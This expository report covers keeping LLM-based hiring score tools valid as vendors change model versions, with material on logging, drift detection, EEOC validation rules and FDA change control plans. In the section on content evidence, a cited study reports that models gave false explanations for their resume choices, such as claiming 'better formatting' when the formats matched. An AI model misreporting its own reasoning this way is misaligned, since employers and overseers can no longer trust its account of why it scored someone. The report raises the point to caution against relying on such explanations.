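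A closer precedent is a change of interviewer or essay marker. Employers have always tolerated such changes, but trained markers differ less than models do. Sunkavalli (2026), in *LLM Judges as Raters*, compared human and model markers on four sets of English school essays. Average severity differed by 0.7% to 1.0% of the score range between two trained people, and by 15% to 33% across 11 language models. A range across 11 judges will naturally exceed a gap between two, but on a like-for-like measure the models' severity still varied 8 to 15 times as much as the people's.

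Equating can correct some of this. When Sunkavalli moved from one version of Claude Sonnet to the next, average scores on a separate set of Portuguese essays fell by 133 points out of 1,000. Calibrating each version on 100 essays with human scores removed almost all of that drop. It helped much less with individual essays, where the typical error against the human scores fell from 191 points to 160 across the models. An employer that interviews the top 20% gains nothing from equating, because the conversion keeps applicants in the same order and so can't restore the old order if a new model has changed it.

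### Freezing and logging a version

To freeze a version is to keep everything needed to run it again. To log it is to record what it consisted of. An employer with a hosted model can often manage only the log, which should contain at least the following:

- **Model.** For a model whose weights (its learned numbers) the vendor holds, record a digital fingerprint of the file and the software that runs it. For a hosted model, record the provider's exact dated identifier. The identifier does not guarantee access: during Sunkavalli's study, the provider withdrew one of the 12 models.
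- **Prompt.** This includes any standing instructions that the vendor's software adds. When Guo replaced such instructions with a single line, the older Opus version's accept share fell from 82% to 57%.
- **Sampling settings.** Temperature controls how much randomness goes into the output. Some current models allow no control over it. Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026), in *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, found that two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, accept only the default temperature when their reasoning is switched on.
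- **Inputs and retrieval sources.** Record the file format and anything the software looks up. Rhea, Markey and colleagues (2022), in *An External Stability Audit Framework to Test the Validity of Personality Prediction*, discovered that one hiring product, on finding a LinkedIn address in a résumé, scored the LinkedIn profile instead. It also linked that profile to the applicant's email address and reused it for later résumés.
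- **Parser.** This is the code that turns the model's reply into a number. In the experiments behind *Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation sometimes strengthen Large Language Model scores* (2025), a limit of ten tokens (word fragments) cut some replies off before the score appeared.
- **Cutoff.** Include the rule for breaking ties, which matters when a model gives many applicants the same round number.
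- **Dates.** Record the first and last application that the version scored.

Only a party that holds the model's weights can properly freeze a version. According to *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025), a fine-tuned Llama model gave identical scores on repeated runs at temperature zero, but OpenAI's hosted GPT-4 did not. Choosing a model with public weights is not enough if another company hosts it, because that company can change how it runs the model.

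### Detecting a change that nobody announced

The log shows what the vendor said it was running. To find out whether that is still true, the employer can rescore the same applications at intervals:

1. Set aside about 100 stored applications that cover the whole score range, with extra ones near the cutoff.
2. On the day a version goes live, score each of them five times to learn how much scores vary from run to run.
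3. Rescore them every week, through the same route that real applications take.
4. Compare the average, the rank order and the membership of the top fifth with the first day's results, and investigate any movement larger than the run-to-run variation.

The number of applications needed depends on the smallest shift worth detecting. If s is the standard deviation of the changes in individual scores and d is the average shift, an 80% chance of detecting the shift requires about (2.8 × s / d)² applications. On a 100-point scale with s = 8, detecting a four-point shift takes about 31 applications, and detecting a two-point shift takes about 125. Sunkavalli found that 20 essays were enough to detect four of five version changes most of the time, but detecting the smallest change, 19 points in 1,000, took about 100.

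An employer that tests for a change in scores every week at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a year. It should also not rely on the average alone, because a new model that raises half the applicants' scores and lowers the other half's by the same amount leaves the average unchanged. For an employer that picks the top fifth, this kind of change is more harmful than a uniform shift in scores.

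Researchers have also built cheaper alarms that do not use applications. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) sent the single letter "x" every hour for more than four months to 189 endpoints, the addresses through which customers reach a hosted model. They recorded the probabilities each model gave to possible first tokens of its reply and looked for sudden jumps. They found 37 suspected changes, or a little under one per endpoint per year. Models with public weights accounted for 34 of these, and none affected OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Two of the companies they asked about earlier suspected changes replied that they could not share details, and one of the two added that it makes changes regularly.

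This alarm costs about 14 cents a year per endpoint, but only 23% of the endpoints the team could reach on a large marketplace return the probabilities it needs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a method that needs only the reply text. It uses inputs for which even a tiny change in the model greatly changes the output. Neither method shows whether hiring scores changed. *You've Changed* (2025) acknowledges the same limit in its own detector and argues that providers should document their updates. An alarm is a reason to rescore the fixed applications early. Usually only the vendor can run one, because the employer has no direct connection to the model, but the employer can still submit its fixed applications through the ordinary application form.

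### How far scores move

The best-known test of this kind on commercial hiring products predates current language models. Between November 2020 and September 2021, Rhea and colleagues bought access to Humantic AI and Crystal, which predicted applicants' personality traits from résumés and social media profiles. They recruited 94 graduate students at New York University, submitted each student's materials in several forms and at several times, and correlated the resulting scores. They set the standard at a correlation of at least 0.90, a common minimum for tests used to make decisions about individuals. Each range below runs from the least stable trait to the most stable.

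| What differed between the two scores | Crystal | Humantic AI |
|---|---|---|
| File format of the same résumé | 0.82 to 0.92 | 0.98 to 0.998 |
| Résumé or LinkedIn profile | 0.23 to 0.53 | As low as 0.09 |
| Same résumé, scored about a month later | Identical | 0.96 to 0.998 |
| LinkedIn profile, scored 7 to 10 months later | 0.53 to 0.87 | 0.23 to 0.77 |

The products were steady over one month, and the large differences came from the inputs. The last row is ambiguous because the students could have edited their profiles in the meantime and neither vendor disclosed when it updated its models. A version log would have resolved the ambiguity. The audit covered a small group of technical students and did not measure job performance, so it shows that the scores were unstable but not how well they predicted any outcome.

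None of the language model studies from 2025 and 2026 compares scores with later job performance either, and several use essays or research papers instead of applications. But they do separate the effects of repeated runs, prompt wording and model version on scores, which the audit could not.

Running the same model again can change who is shortlisted, even when the usual agreement statistics are high. Ul Haq and colleagues scored 572 résumés for 11 jobs seven times with each model, without changing anything between runs. Agreement between runs, on a scale where 1 is perfect, was 0.942 for GPT-6 Luna and 0.987 for GPT-6.1 Sol. Yet an average of 30% of the five-person shortlist changed from run to run for Luna and 18% for Sol, partly because of ties at the cutoff. A third model, Laya, gave identical scores every time but separated suitable from unsuitable résumés barely better than chance.

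Rewording a prompt can do more damage. In *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026) wrote four paraphrases of each scoring prompt and had people confirm that the paraphrases described the same task. They measured agreement with kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.89 across five runs of an unchanged prompt. The paper's headline figure across paraphrases was 0.24, although its values by model and task average 0.40. People who worked from the same paraphrases reached 0.80. Kappa is a harsh measure here because a paraphrase that raised every score by one point would lower kappa without changing anyone's rank.

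*Prompt perturbation and fraction facilitation* avoids that problem by correlating the scores with an outside standard. Google's Gemma 3 rated the quality of 2,780 research articles under prompts that meant the same thing. The correlation with the standard ran from 0.176 to 0.279 depending on the wording. That difference is too large to be chance with so many articles, and one that size would matter a great deal to the call-center employer, whose validity coefficient is 0.25.

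A new model version often changes how strict the scores are. Across Sunkavalli's five version changes, the average score rose twice and fell three times, by 19 to 133 points out of 1,000. The 133-point drop hardly affected the correlation with human scores, which was 0.51 before and 0.53 after. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in hiring, where different models largely agreed on which candidates were better but their average scores ranged from 2.42 to 4.40. Even models from the same provider can differ widely. In *Fairness Is Not Enough* (2025), Google's slower Gemini model rated an underqualified résumé nearly 30 points lower than the faster one did.

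The ranking of applicants also changes. Guo asked each model to place papers in percentiles. On 57 papers, the percentiles from the older and newer Opus versions correlated at 0.73, compared with 0.87 and 0.94 between two runs of the same version. If the employer's scores behaved like this and followed a normal distribution, about 80 of its 200 monthly interview places would go to different people after the update. About 35 to 55 would go to different people if the employer ran one version twice, so much of the change after the update would be ordinary noise.

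*LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (Zhang and Yang, 2026) compared how three pairs of models with public weights scored research proposals. Switching versions within a pair changed between 37% and 59% of the top 30%. After subtracting run-to-run noise, the version accounted for 12, 14 and 35 percentage points. In the worst case, a minor release of Mistral Small gave 93% of the proposals the same score, though it still wrote specific comments on each. The release did not have this problem with computer code, so a vendor that tested it on another task could easily have missed the failure.

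Purdue's experience is the closest to the employer's situation. Aggarwal and colleagues scored their 1,200 statements out of 18 points with three OpenAI models. The three scores differed by an average of about two points or less for statements that GPT-5.2 scored 13 or higher, and by four or more for statements it scored below 10. This is mildly reassuring for an employer that interviews only the top scorers, although sorting people by one model's score can itself produce part of this pattern. The team also had to revisit its set of human-scored examples when it changed models.

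### Sorting changes into three classes

Zhang and Yang propose sorting version changes by their effect on scores. If a new version changes only the level of the scores, they would recalibrate. If it changes how people rank, they would rescore everyone with one version. If it bunches scores together so that they no longer distinguish people, they would reject it. Their threshold for rejection, chosen by convention, is more than half of a test set receiving the same score.

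An employer has to decide how to handle a change before it knows the effect, so it needs a starting class for each kind of change. The first class covers changes that cannot alter a score or a decision, and it still requires a log entry and a rescoring of the fixed applications. The second class covers changes that can alter a score or a decision and that the employer can judge using its archive set, which is its stored applications with known job outcomes. This class adds a comparison with those outcomes. The third class covers changes that the archive set is not sufficient to judge, and it requires collecting new outcomes.

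| Change | Starting class | What would move it to another class |
|---|---|---|
| New layout for the recruiter's report | No new evidence | If the layout makes some applicants easier to overlook, test it as a change to the decision |
| Corrected typo in the prompt, or the same weights on new servers | No new evidence | If scores move more than between two runs of the old version, test on stored data |
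| Reworded prompt, new sampling settings or new parser | Test on stored data | None, unless the new version needs information that the archive lacks |
| New base model, announced or silent | Test on stored data | If the archive is too small or too old to give an answer, run a new study |
| Retraining or fine-tuning | Test on stored data that the vendor did not train on | If the vendor trained on the whole archive, run a new study |
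| New cutoff for the same interview decision | Test on stored data | If the score begins to decide who is hired, not just who is interviewed, run a new study |
| New question on the form, or a new data source | New study | If the stored applications already contain the information, test on those |
| Same version, used for a different job | New study | If the two jobs involve substantially the same major work, the existing study may carry over |
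| Same version, but the job itself has changed | New study | If some stored ratings describe the job as it is now, test on those first |

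## Collecting the first validity evidence so that later versions can be tested

An employer can test an update on stored data only if it kept the right data from its first study. The call-center employer needed only a spreadsheet of 400 scores and 400 ratings to learn whether the January version predicted supervisor ratings. To test a later version, it needs the original applications, so that the new version can score them, and ratings that the January scores did not influence. An employer that discovers this after the study has ended may have to spend another 14 months repeating it.

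### Which updates each kind of evidence covers

Criterion-related evidence applies to the scores in the study. When a new version produces different scores, even close agreement with the old ones doesn't settle how well it predicts. If the two sets of scores correlate at ρ, and the old scores correlate with ratings at r, the new scores' correlation with ratings can lie anywhere in the range

ρr ± √((1 − ρ²)(1 − r²)).

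With ρ = 0.9 and r = 0.25, that range is −0.20 to 0.65, though the extremes are very unlikely. If the differences between the versions are unrelated to performance, the new correlation will be 0.9 × 0.25, or about 0.23, but the employer needs ratings to find out whether they are unrelated.

Content evidence is easier to carry over to a new model. If applicants answer three customer complaints, as in the earlier example, the exercise resembles the job just as much when a new model marks it. The employer only has to check that the new model follows the marking instructions, which it can do within days by comparing the model's marks with those of trained people.

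An employer with construct evidence that its score measures reading comprehension can quickly check a new version against an established comprehension test, provided that the people in the first study took that test. This check is not enough by itself. Nancy Tippins told the EEOC on SIOP's behalf (*Testimony of Nancy T. Tippins*) that a correlation between two measures of customer service shows only that the measures are related, and does not support a prediction about job performance. Section 14D of the EEOC guidelines similarly calls for a criterion-related study in addition to the construct evidence, done either by the employer or elsewhere under the rules for borrowed studies.

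The first study can collect all three kinds of evidence from the same people. Adding an established test and a set of human marks would cost little compared with hiring and rating 400 people, and the employer could check a new version against either before any new ratings exist.

### Content evidence for a language model

Under section 14C of the guidelines, content evidence requires the selection procedure to be a representative sample of the work, or of a skill the work needs. The agencies ruled out relying mainly on content evidence for traits such as intelligence, judgment and leadership. A prompt that asks a model to rate each applicant's "potential" therefore cannot be validated this way, whichever model is used. An employer that ranks people, as this one does, must also show that higher scores are likely to mean better performance.

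Experts disagree about how often machine scoring can meet this standard. Campion (2025) argues in *Can Legal and Professional Personnel Selection Principles be Met With Machine Learning* that developers can list what a model scores and how heavily it weights each item. One model for a customer-service exercise scored words such as "apologize" and "resolve", which a manager could easily compare with the job. Tippins considers content studies possible in theory but notes that many AI-based tests use hundreds or thousands of variables, too many for experts to judge.

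Campion's argument is convincing for models that count words and phrases, but a rented language model doesn't come with a list of the features it uses. The employer knows the prompt but not which parts of an application raised the score. Asking the model to explain its score doesn't solve this. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that when models chose between equally qualified candidates, their explanations were sometimes false, such as "better formatting" when the two résumés had similar formats.

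A better approach is to change the application and see whether the score changes. Castleman and colleagues collected 186 job advertisements and used language models to write a résumé for each that met exactly the required qualifications. They then made weaker versions by removing one to three required qualifications and stronger versions by adding one to three preferred ones. Nine models compared the résumés in pairs and selected one résumé as better or selected neither. The table gives the share of correct selections for six of the models. Where it shows a range, the ends are the results for résumés written by Claude and by Gemini.

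| Model | One qualification apart | Three qualifications apart |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% |

Most models' errors were overwhelmingly refusals to choose rather than choices of the weaker candidate. Accuracy fell by about nine percentage points on average with real résumés from an online forum. Newer and larger models generally did better, so models released since the study may do better still.

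The paper calls this accuracy "criterion validity", but its criterion is the advertisement's list of qualifications, not job performance. A model could get every pair right and still fail to predict performance if the list was wrong. The method is still useful for updates because it needs no ratings and the employer can write new pairs for every version. For example, the employer could delete the customer-service experience from 50 stored applications and check that the scores fall, then change the applicants' hobbies and check that the scores don't fall.

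### Building the archive set

The archive set should include people whom the score would have rejected. Section 14B(1) of the guidelines does not require an employer to hire anyone for the sake of a study, and hiring these people is likely to lower average performance. By the earlier estimate, applicants in the top fifth perform about 0.35 standard deviations above the mean, so the employer gave up roughly that much performance per hire, on average, across its 400 hires. In return, it has ratings for about 320 people who scored below the top fifth.

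A cheaper design reserves some interview places for a lottery. Of the 200 interviews each month, 160 could go to the top scorers and 40 to applicants drawn at random from the other 840. If both groups pass the interview at the same rate, about 10 of the month's 50 hires will come from the lottery. Each lottery hire represents 84 applicants and each of the other hires represents 4, so the analysis must weight them accordingly. Because the weights are unequal, the 50 hires provide only about as much information as 14 people hired without using the score. The draw has to be random because if recruiters picked the 40, their preferences would influence who enters the archive set.

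Neither design produces a random sample of applicants, because everyone sampled passed an interview and accepted an offer. Under Section 14B(4), the sample should represent the candidates normally available, including their race, sex and ethnic groups, as far as feasible.

For each person, the employer should store the original application and a dated copy of anything the tool looked up. It should also ask applicants for more information than the current version uses. Campion recommends detailed application forms over résumés, which tend to be one-page summaries of highlights. If the form already asks about past duties and accomplishments, the employer can test a later version that uses those answers without starting a new study. It cannot collect equivalent answers afterwards, because people who have worked in the job for six months will answer differently.

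Supervisors should rate new agents without seeing their selection scores or knowing who came in through the lottery. Under Section 14B(3), selection scores should not enter into the judgments of performance used as a criterion. A supervisor who knows that a new agent scored 92 may rate that agent more generously, which makes the January version look more valid than it is. Because the ratings then partly repeat the January scores, any later version that scores applicants differently will look worse, even if it predicts actual performance better.

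The employer should also store the parts of each rating separately, along with records such as errors, absences and length of service. If the job moves from telephone to chat, the employer can then drop the parts that no longer matter. A second rater makes the ratings more reliable. Suppose one supervisor's ratings have a reliability of 0.6, meaning that two supervisors' ratings of the same people correlate at 0.6. Averaging two supervisors' ratings raises the reliability to 0.75, and raises a correlation of 0.25 between selection scores and ratings to about 0.28. The number of people needed to detect that correlation falls from 123 to about 98.

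The vendor has to see the applications to score them, but the employer should withhold the ratings, because a developer who has both can tune the model to the archive set. The contract should also bar the vendor and its model provider from training on the application text. If the vendor needs examples with outcomes, the employer can supply them from ordinary hires outside the archive set.

If it must lend part of the archive set, it should hold back the most recent cohort, whose applications are likely to be most similar to future ones. Holding back the last two months of the study would reserve only 100 people, and a correlation of 0.25 among them has a 95% interval from about 0.06 to 0.43. Repeated testing can also gradually make an archive set less reliable as a test, even if the vendor never sees a rating.

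### Consent and deletion

Section 15B(11) of the guidelines lists the individual data that an employer should keep from a criterion-related study. The data include each person's scores, ratings, age, sex and race or ethnic group, and the ratings each supervisor gave, but not names or social security numbers. However, an application normally has a name at the top, which may affect the score a language model gives. If the employer deletes the names, later versions will score something different from a real application. The employer can instead keep the original applications under restricted access and link them to a separate research file by a code number.

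The employer should tell applicants that it may rescore their materials to test later software, and ask new hires for permission to link those materials to their ratings. Some laws require more. The Illinois Artificial Intelligence Video Interview Act, as Campion summarizes it, requires employers that use automated video interviews to inform candidates, get their consent, refrain from sharing the videos and eventually erase them. If an applicant requests deletion, the act gives the employer 30 days to comply.

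The call-center employer scores written applications, so the act does not apply to it. If it added recorded interviews in Illinois, deletion requests could shrink its archive set at any time, and sending old recordings to a new vendor might violate the limit on sharing. Deletions can also bias the remaining set if, for example, people who left the company unhappy are more likely to request them. After each batch of deletions, the employer should recalculate the January version's correlation among the people still in the set, so that it compares old and new versions on the same people.

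### Range restriction

An employer that studies only its ordinary hires will see a much lower correlation than exists among all applicants. Everyone hired has a high score, so the scores differ little and other causes account for most of the differences in performance. Let u be the standard deviation of scores among hires divided by the standard deviation among all applicants. The correlation among hires is then

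r(hires) = ur / √(1 − r² + u²r²).

If scores are normally distributed and the employer hires at random from the top 20%, u is about 0.47. A true correlation of 0.25 then appears as

0.47 × 0.25 / √(1 − 0.0625 + 0.0138) ≈ 0.12.

Detecting a correlation of 0.12 with 80% power takes about 540 people, or nearly 11 months of hiring. The employer can reverse the calculation to estimate the correlation among all applicants:

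r = (r(hires) / u) / √(1 − r(hires)² + r(hires)² / u²).

This correction turns 0.12 back into 0.25, but it also widens the interval. After a year and 600 hires, the interval around 0.12 is about 0.04 to 0.20, which becomes 0.09 to 0.40 after correction. The interval from the 400 people hired without using the score was narrower, at 0.16 to 0.34.

The correction also assumes that the relation between scores and performance is the same straight line among rejected applicants, for whom there are no ratings. The simple formula works only if the employer selected people on this score alone, but here the employer also used an interview. *Guidance for the interpretation of validity coefficients*, from the test publisher SHL, notes that most validation studies are concurrent, testing people already in the job, but that analysts often correct them as if they were studies of selected applicants, which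 can overstate validity. Section 15B(8) of the EEOC guidelines requires reports to show the uncorrected correlation alongside any adjusted one.

Range restriction also biases an employer's comparison of an old model version with a new one. The employer's hires passed the old version's cutoff, so their old scores vary less than their new ones. Suppose both versions have a true correlation of 0.25 with performance and correlate with each other at 0.73, as the percentiles from two Claude Opus versions did in Guo's test. Among these hires, the old version would have a correlation of 0.12 with performance and the new one about 0.14. The new version looks better only because the employer has not yet used it to select anyone. This bias does not arise among people hired without using the score.

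### Tuning on the same sample

A model looks more accurate than it is on the people whose ratings were used to train it, because it has partly fitted coincidences. If a regression uses k features unrelated to performance and the sample has n people, the squared correlation between its predictions and the ratings will average k / (n − 1). With 25 such features and 400 people, that is 0.063, which corresponds to a correlation of about 0.25. The employer's entire result could therefore come from this fitting if its vendor had fitted 25 such features to the same people.

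Choosing among prompts has the same effect on a smaller scale. Suppose an administrator tries 20 wordings, all with a true correlation of 0.25, whose scores correlate with one another at 0.8. The best wording would show a correlation of about 0.29 among the 400 people.

Section 14B(7) of the guidelines covers both practices. The agencies warned against computing optimal weights in one sample, and against relying on a few procedures picked from many studied, unless the employer uses a suitable safeguard. They named two safeguards, a large sample and cross-validation, which means fitting a model on some people and testing it on others. In a common form of cross-validation, the researcher divides the 400 people into five groups of 80, fits the model to four groups, scores the fifth, and repeats this until every group has been scored. Each person's score then comes from a model that was not fitted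 to that person's rating.

Cross-validation works only if every choice is made again in each round. If an administrator picked the prompt after looking at all 400 ratings, dividing the people into groups afterwards does not remove the advantage this gave the prompt. Random groups also mix early and late hires, so testing on them reveals little about how the model will do with future applicants. The most recent cohort is a better test.

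The guidelines' standard for statistical significance is easier to meet. Under section 14B(5), a procedure generally counts as related to the criterion if the result is significant at the 0.05 level. A correlation of about 0.10 is enough with 400 people, and about 0.04 is enough with 2,000. The guidelines set no minimum correlation, but under section 14B(6), a procedure with a large adverse impact is subject to close review if a large study finds a low correlation. A non-significant result need not discourage further study.

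### How well machine scores have predicted job performance

Campion's review covers nearly 20 studies published since 2016. It concludes that machine-learning scores predict performance about as well as tests of mental ability, with correlations of about 0.20 before statistical corrections and 0.40 after. The studies differ considerably in what they scored and what they predicted.

| What the model scored | Whose materials | What the scores predicted |
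|---|---|---|
| Applications and accounts of past accomplishments (2016) | Professional candidates | Trained people's hiring ratings, not job performance |
| Work histories in applications (2019) | Schoolteachers | Job performance and turnover |
| Answers to assessments (2023) | Managers and technical professionals | Supervisor ratings |
| Answers to assessments (2023) | Warehouse workers | Performance and turnover together |
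| Automated video interviews (2024) | Call center and maintenance employees | Supervisor ratings |

The 2023 results come from *Improving measurement and prediction in personnel selection*, which also found that algorithms can generalize across assessment questions. This is encouraging for an employer that replaces a question, but the finding concerns models trained on assessment answers, not a language model reading an application form.

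The evidence justifies taking machine scoring seriously, but it doesn't show that this employer's tool works. Most of the models were built for a particular purpose and trained on people with known outcomes. Campion, who co-authored some of the studies and is enthusiastic about the technology, says training requires at least many hundreds of people and expects generic vendor products to predict less well than custom ones.

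The newest studies of job performance in the review are from 2024. When Campion wrote it in mid-2025, research on scoring candidates with general-purpose language models was in progress or unpublished. Campion thought these models were unlikely to match purpose-built ones and advised against laypeople using them for scoring.

The call-center employer's correlation of 0.25 is plausible given these figures, but its own study is the main evidence for it. Another employer planning a first study might do better to assume 0.20. It would then need about 194 people to have 80% power to detect any relation. A larger sample, such as 400, is worth the expense if later versions will depend on it.

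### SIOP's recommendations on consistency and updates

The 2018 edition of SIOP's *Principles*, revised to agree with the 2014 *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing*, treats validity as a single concept with several sources of evidence. Tippins testified that it also calls for more from a job analysis than the EEOC guidelines do. The analysis should establish which skills and other characteristics to measure, and a correlation alone does not make a score relevant to the job. The call-center employer's study succeeded in finding a correlation, but the employer still needs to explain what its score measures.

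A SIOP task force set out five requirements for AI-based assessments in 2022, and a detailed supplement followed in 2023. As Tippins summarized them, the assessments should:

- have content and scoring that clearly relate to the job;
- produce fair and unbiased scores;
- produce consistent scores, for example when someone takes the assessment again;
- accurately predict job performance or another relevant outcome;
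- come with documentation of every step, so that others can verify and audit the work.

The employer has to test consistency separately because a validity coefficient barely reflects it. If two runs of the same model correlate at 0.94, averaging a great many runs would raise the validity coefficient only from 0.25 to about 0.26, yet a single rerun can change who gets an interview. In the first study, the employer should therefore score every application several times and store every result. It could also ask some participants to fill in the form again a few weeks later, because a model that scores one text identically every time can still give very different scores to two texts by the same person.

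Tippins said that testing professionals want documentation detailed enough for someone else to reproduce the calculations. Developers of AI tools often report average prediction error, whereas psychologists report correlations, which makes procedures hard to compare. An employer should choose one measure in the first study and ask for it with every update.

Psychologists have traditionally updated an assessment when the job or the applicant pool changed substantially, or there was evidence that the assessment had been compromised. Tippins told the EEOC that algorithms that update whenever new data arrive make it hard to document the validity of each version and to compare applicants scored by different versions. She called these significant challenges but did not propose a solution.

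An archive set can help with both problems, since the employer can score the same people with every version and compare the results with the same ratings. A substantial change in the job or the applicant pool is a reason to replace the archive set, because its ratings or applications no longer match current ones.

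## Writing a change plan before the first update

Suppose the January version's scores correlate at 0.25 with the ratings in the archive set, and the February version's correlate at 0.21. The vendor wants to release the February version. Without a limit set beforehand, it is easy to call a drop of 0.04 small, and somebody would probably say the same of 0.08. An employer can protect itself by writing a change plan in advance, which records which updates it will allow, how it will test each one and what result permits release. The most developed example comes from US medical device regulation.

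### The FDA's answer to software that changes

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews many medical devices before they go on sale. A manufacturer generally needs another review before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. *Predetermined Change Control Plans* points out that this kind of approval assumes a product stays in its approved form, so it is a poor fit for software that its maker keeps retraining.

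Review is also slow. Most devices take a route called the 510(k), in which the manufacturer shows that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* (Almarie, Gonzalez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2025) found that the median 510(k) review of a machine learning-enabled device took 151 days in 2024. A company that updates its device monthly would have about five more versions ready before it could release the first.

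In 2019 the FDA suggested that manufacturers describe future changes in their original application so that it could review them in advance. The agency calls this description a predetermined change control plan (PCCP). Congress put the idea into law in December 2022 by adding section 515C to the Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (21 U.S.C. § 360e–4). Under that section, a manufacturer needs no new application for a change consistent with an authorized plan.

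Congress attached two conditions that an employer could borrow. The device must be safe and effective without any of the planned changes, so a company cannot get a weak product authorized by promising to improve it. And when a company claims that a later device is equivalent to this one, the FDA must compare the later device with the version it reviewed, not one since changed under the plan. Otherwise, changes the FDA had not examined could become the standard for the next product.

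The FDA published its final guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), on December 4, 2024. *FDA Final Guidance on PCCP* (Yoo, 2025) reports that the agency reissued it on August 18, 2025. The 2025 edition has the same three parts. The guidance is not binding, and a manufacturer may satisfy the law in another way.

In August 2026, the FDA issued a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI and asked for comments on how to evaluate them before sale and monitor them afterwards (FDA, 2026). The International Medical Device Regulators Forum has finalized principles for agencies that want to adopt predetermined change control plans (PCCPs), according to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*.

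### The three parts of a plan

The plan starts with a description of modifications. FDA recommends that it cover a limited number of specific changes, each of which the manufacturer can test. The manufacturer also states how often it expects to make the changes, whether software or a person will make them, and whether every customer will get the same ones. Suitable changes include retraining on new data of the same kind, accepting images from another make of scanner, and adding a limited new input such as the patient's age.

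The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will develop, test and release each change. It has four elements:

| Element | What the manufacturer sets out | The equivalent question for a hiring tool |
|---|---|---|
| Data management | How it will collect new data, establish the correct diagnoses, keep test data away from developers and replace old data | Who can see the ratings in the archive set, and when are its applications too old? |
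| Retraining | Which parts may change, by what method, and what triggers retraining | Does the vendor retrain on a schedule or in response to something? |
| Performance evaluation | The study design, measures, statistical tests and pass marks, with comparisons against both the original version and the latest one | How much worse than the January version may a new version be? |
| Update procedures | How the update reaches users, what the manufacturer tells them and how it monitors the device afterwards | Who tells the recruiters, and does everyone in a hiring round get the same version? |

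The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including unintended bias, and explains how the protocol's tests address those risks. It also covers how the changes affect one another and their combined effect. This matters for a scoring model because an administrator may have worded the prompt to suit one base model. A new prompt and a new model could each pass a separate test and still work badly together, so the employer has to test the combination it will use.

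A change is unsuitable for a plan if it takes the device outside its intended use. FDA also considers most changes to the indications for use (the conditions and patients a device is for) too difficult to judge in advance. The manufacturer only needs to document minor changes that would not have needed a new application, and leaves them out of the plan.

If a modified version misses its pass marks, the manufacturer records the failure and does not release the change. It may retest only if an investigation traces the failure to a cause unrelated to the plan. The FDA clarified this exception in the final text (Baumhardt, 2025, *Small Change*). Releasing a significant change outside the plan probably requires a new application, and a company that departs from its plan risks seizure of the product or an injunction. Changing the plan itself also generally requires a new review.

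An employer should be wary of the exception for retesting. The exception makes sense when somebody finds that half the test images were corrupted. But in a hiring study, chance is the most common reason a good version fails, and anyone who wants a second attempt can always give that as the reason.

### One device through an update

Fibresolve is software that examines chest CT scans for signs of idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring lung disease. Its maker, Imvaria, applied to the FDA in June 2022, before section 515C existed, and received authorization in 2024. Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for Imvaria, describe the first update under the device's change plan in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*.

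Version 1 used only the scan. Version 2 adds a second model that also takes the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity, which is the amount of air a person can breathe out after a full breath. If any of these is missing, the software falls back to version 1. Imvaria tested the update on the same 300 patients as the original, none of whom were in the training data. This was possible because the stored records included forced vital capacity for 271 of the patients, although version 1 did not use it.

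| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Found the disease in patients who had it | 34 of 83 (41.0%) | 37 of 83 (44.6%) | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Did not flag patients without it | 188 of 217 (86.6%) | 191 of 217 (88.0%) | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |

Under the plan, the new version could not be more than ten percentage points worse on either measure, and it passed both tests. The two versions disagreed about 10 of the 300 patients. Since one of them had to be right each time, the counts imply that version 2 was right in eight cases and version 1 in two. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe the improvement as modest and not statistically significant.

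The pass mark was generous because it allowed a drop of ten points, nearly a quarter of version 1's 41%. Imvaria based this margin on 31%, the lower end of the interval around version 1's performance. This method rewards imprecision because a smaller original study has a wider interval and so a looser margin. The call-center employer's study had a correlation of 0.25 and an interval that began at 0.16, so the same method would allow a drop of 0.09. If the employer had studied only 100 people, the interval would have begun at 0.06 and the method would have allowed a drop of 0.19, leaving hardly any validity.

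Reusing the 300 patients also carried over the weaknesses of the first study. The update had to meet the same statistical endpoints as the original, and the FDA had written in its *De Novo Classification Request for Fibresolve* that it "disagrees with these endpoints". Imvaria had compared the device's ability to find the disease with that of a panel of experts who applied a strict standard, and its ability to avoid false alarms with a fixed threshold of 80%. Both comparisons favored the device. The scans also dated from 2005 to 2018, so the FDA required a further study with modern images. Testing version 2 on the old scans cannot show how well it works on modern ones.

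Outsiders can learn little about Fibresolve's plan. FDA now recommends that public summaries list the planned changes, the tests and the performance requirements, but its ten-page summary for Fibresolve does not mention a plan. The public account of it comes from the company's paper.

### Uptake and criticism

Almarie and colleagues found change plans for 28 (16.7%) of the 168 AI devices that the FDA authorized in 2024. Radiology accounted for 125 of the 168 devices but only 15 of the 28 plans, so 12% of radiology devices had a plan, compared with 30% of the rest. These figures are probably too low, because they come from public summaries, which leave out plans like Fibresolve's. Most of the manufacturers must also have applied before the final guidance came out in December.

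Almarie and colleagues recorded whether a plan existed, but not what the summary disclosed about it. They found that only 49 of the 168 summaries gave both of the accuracy measures in the Fibresolve table, and only 26 reported the race or ethnicity of the people in the test data. Without this information, a reader who knows that a device has a plan still cannot tell what performance the manufacturer has to maintain, or for whom.

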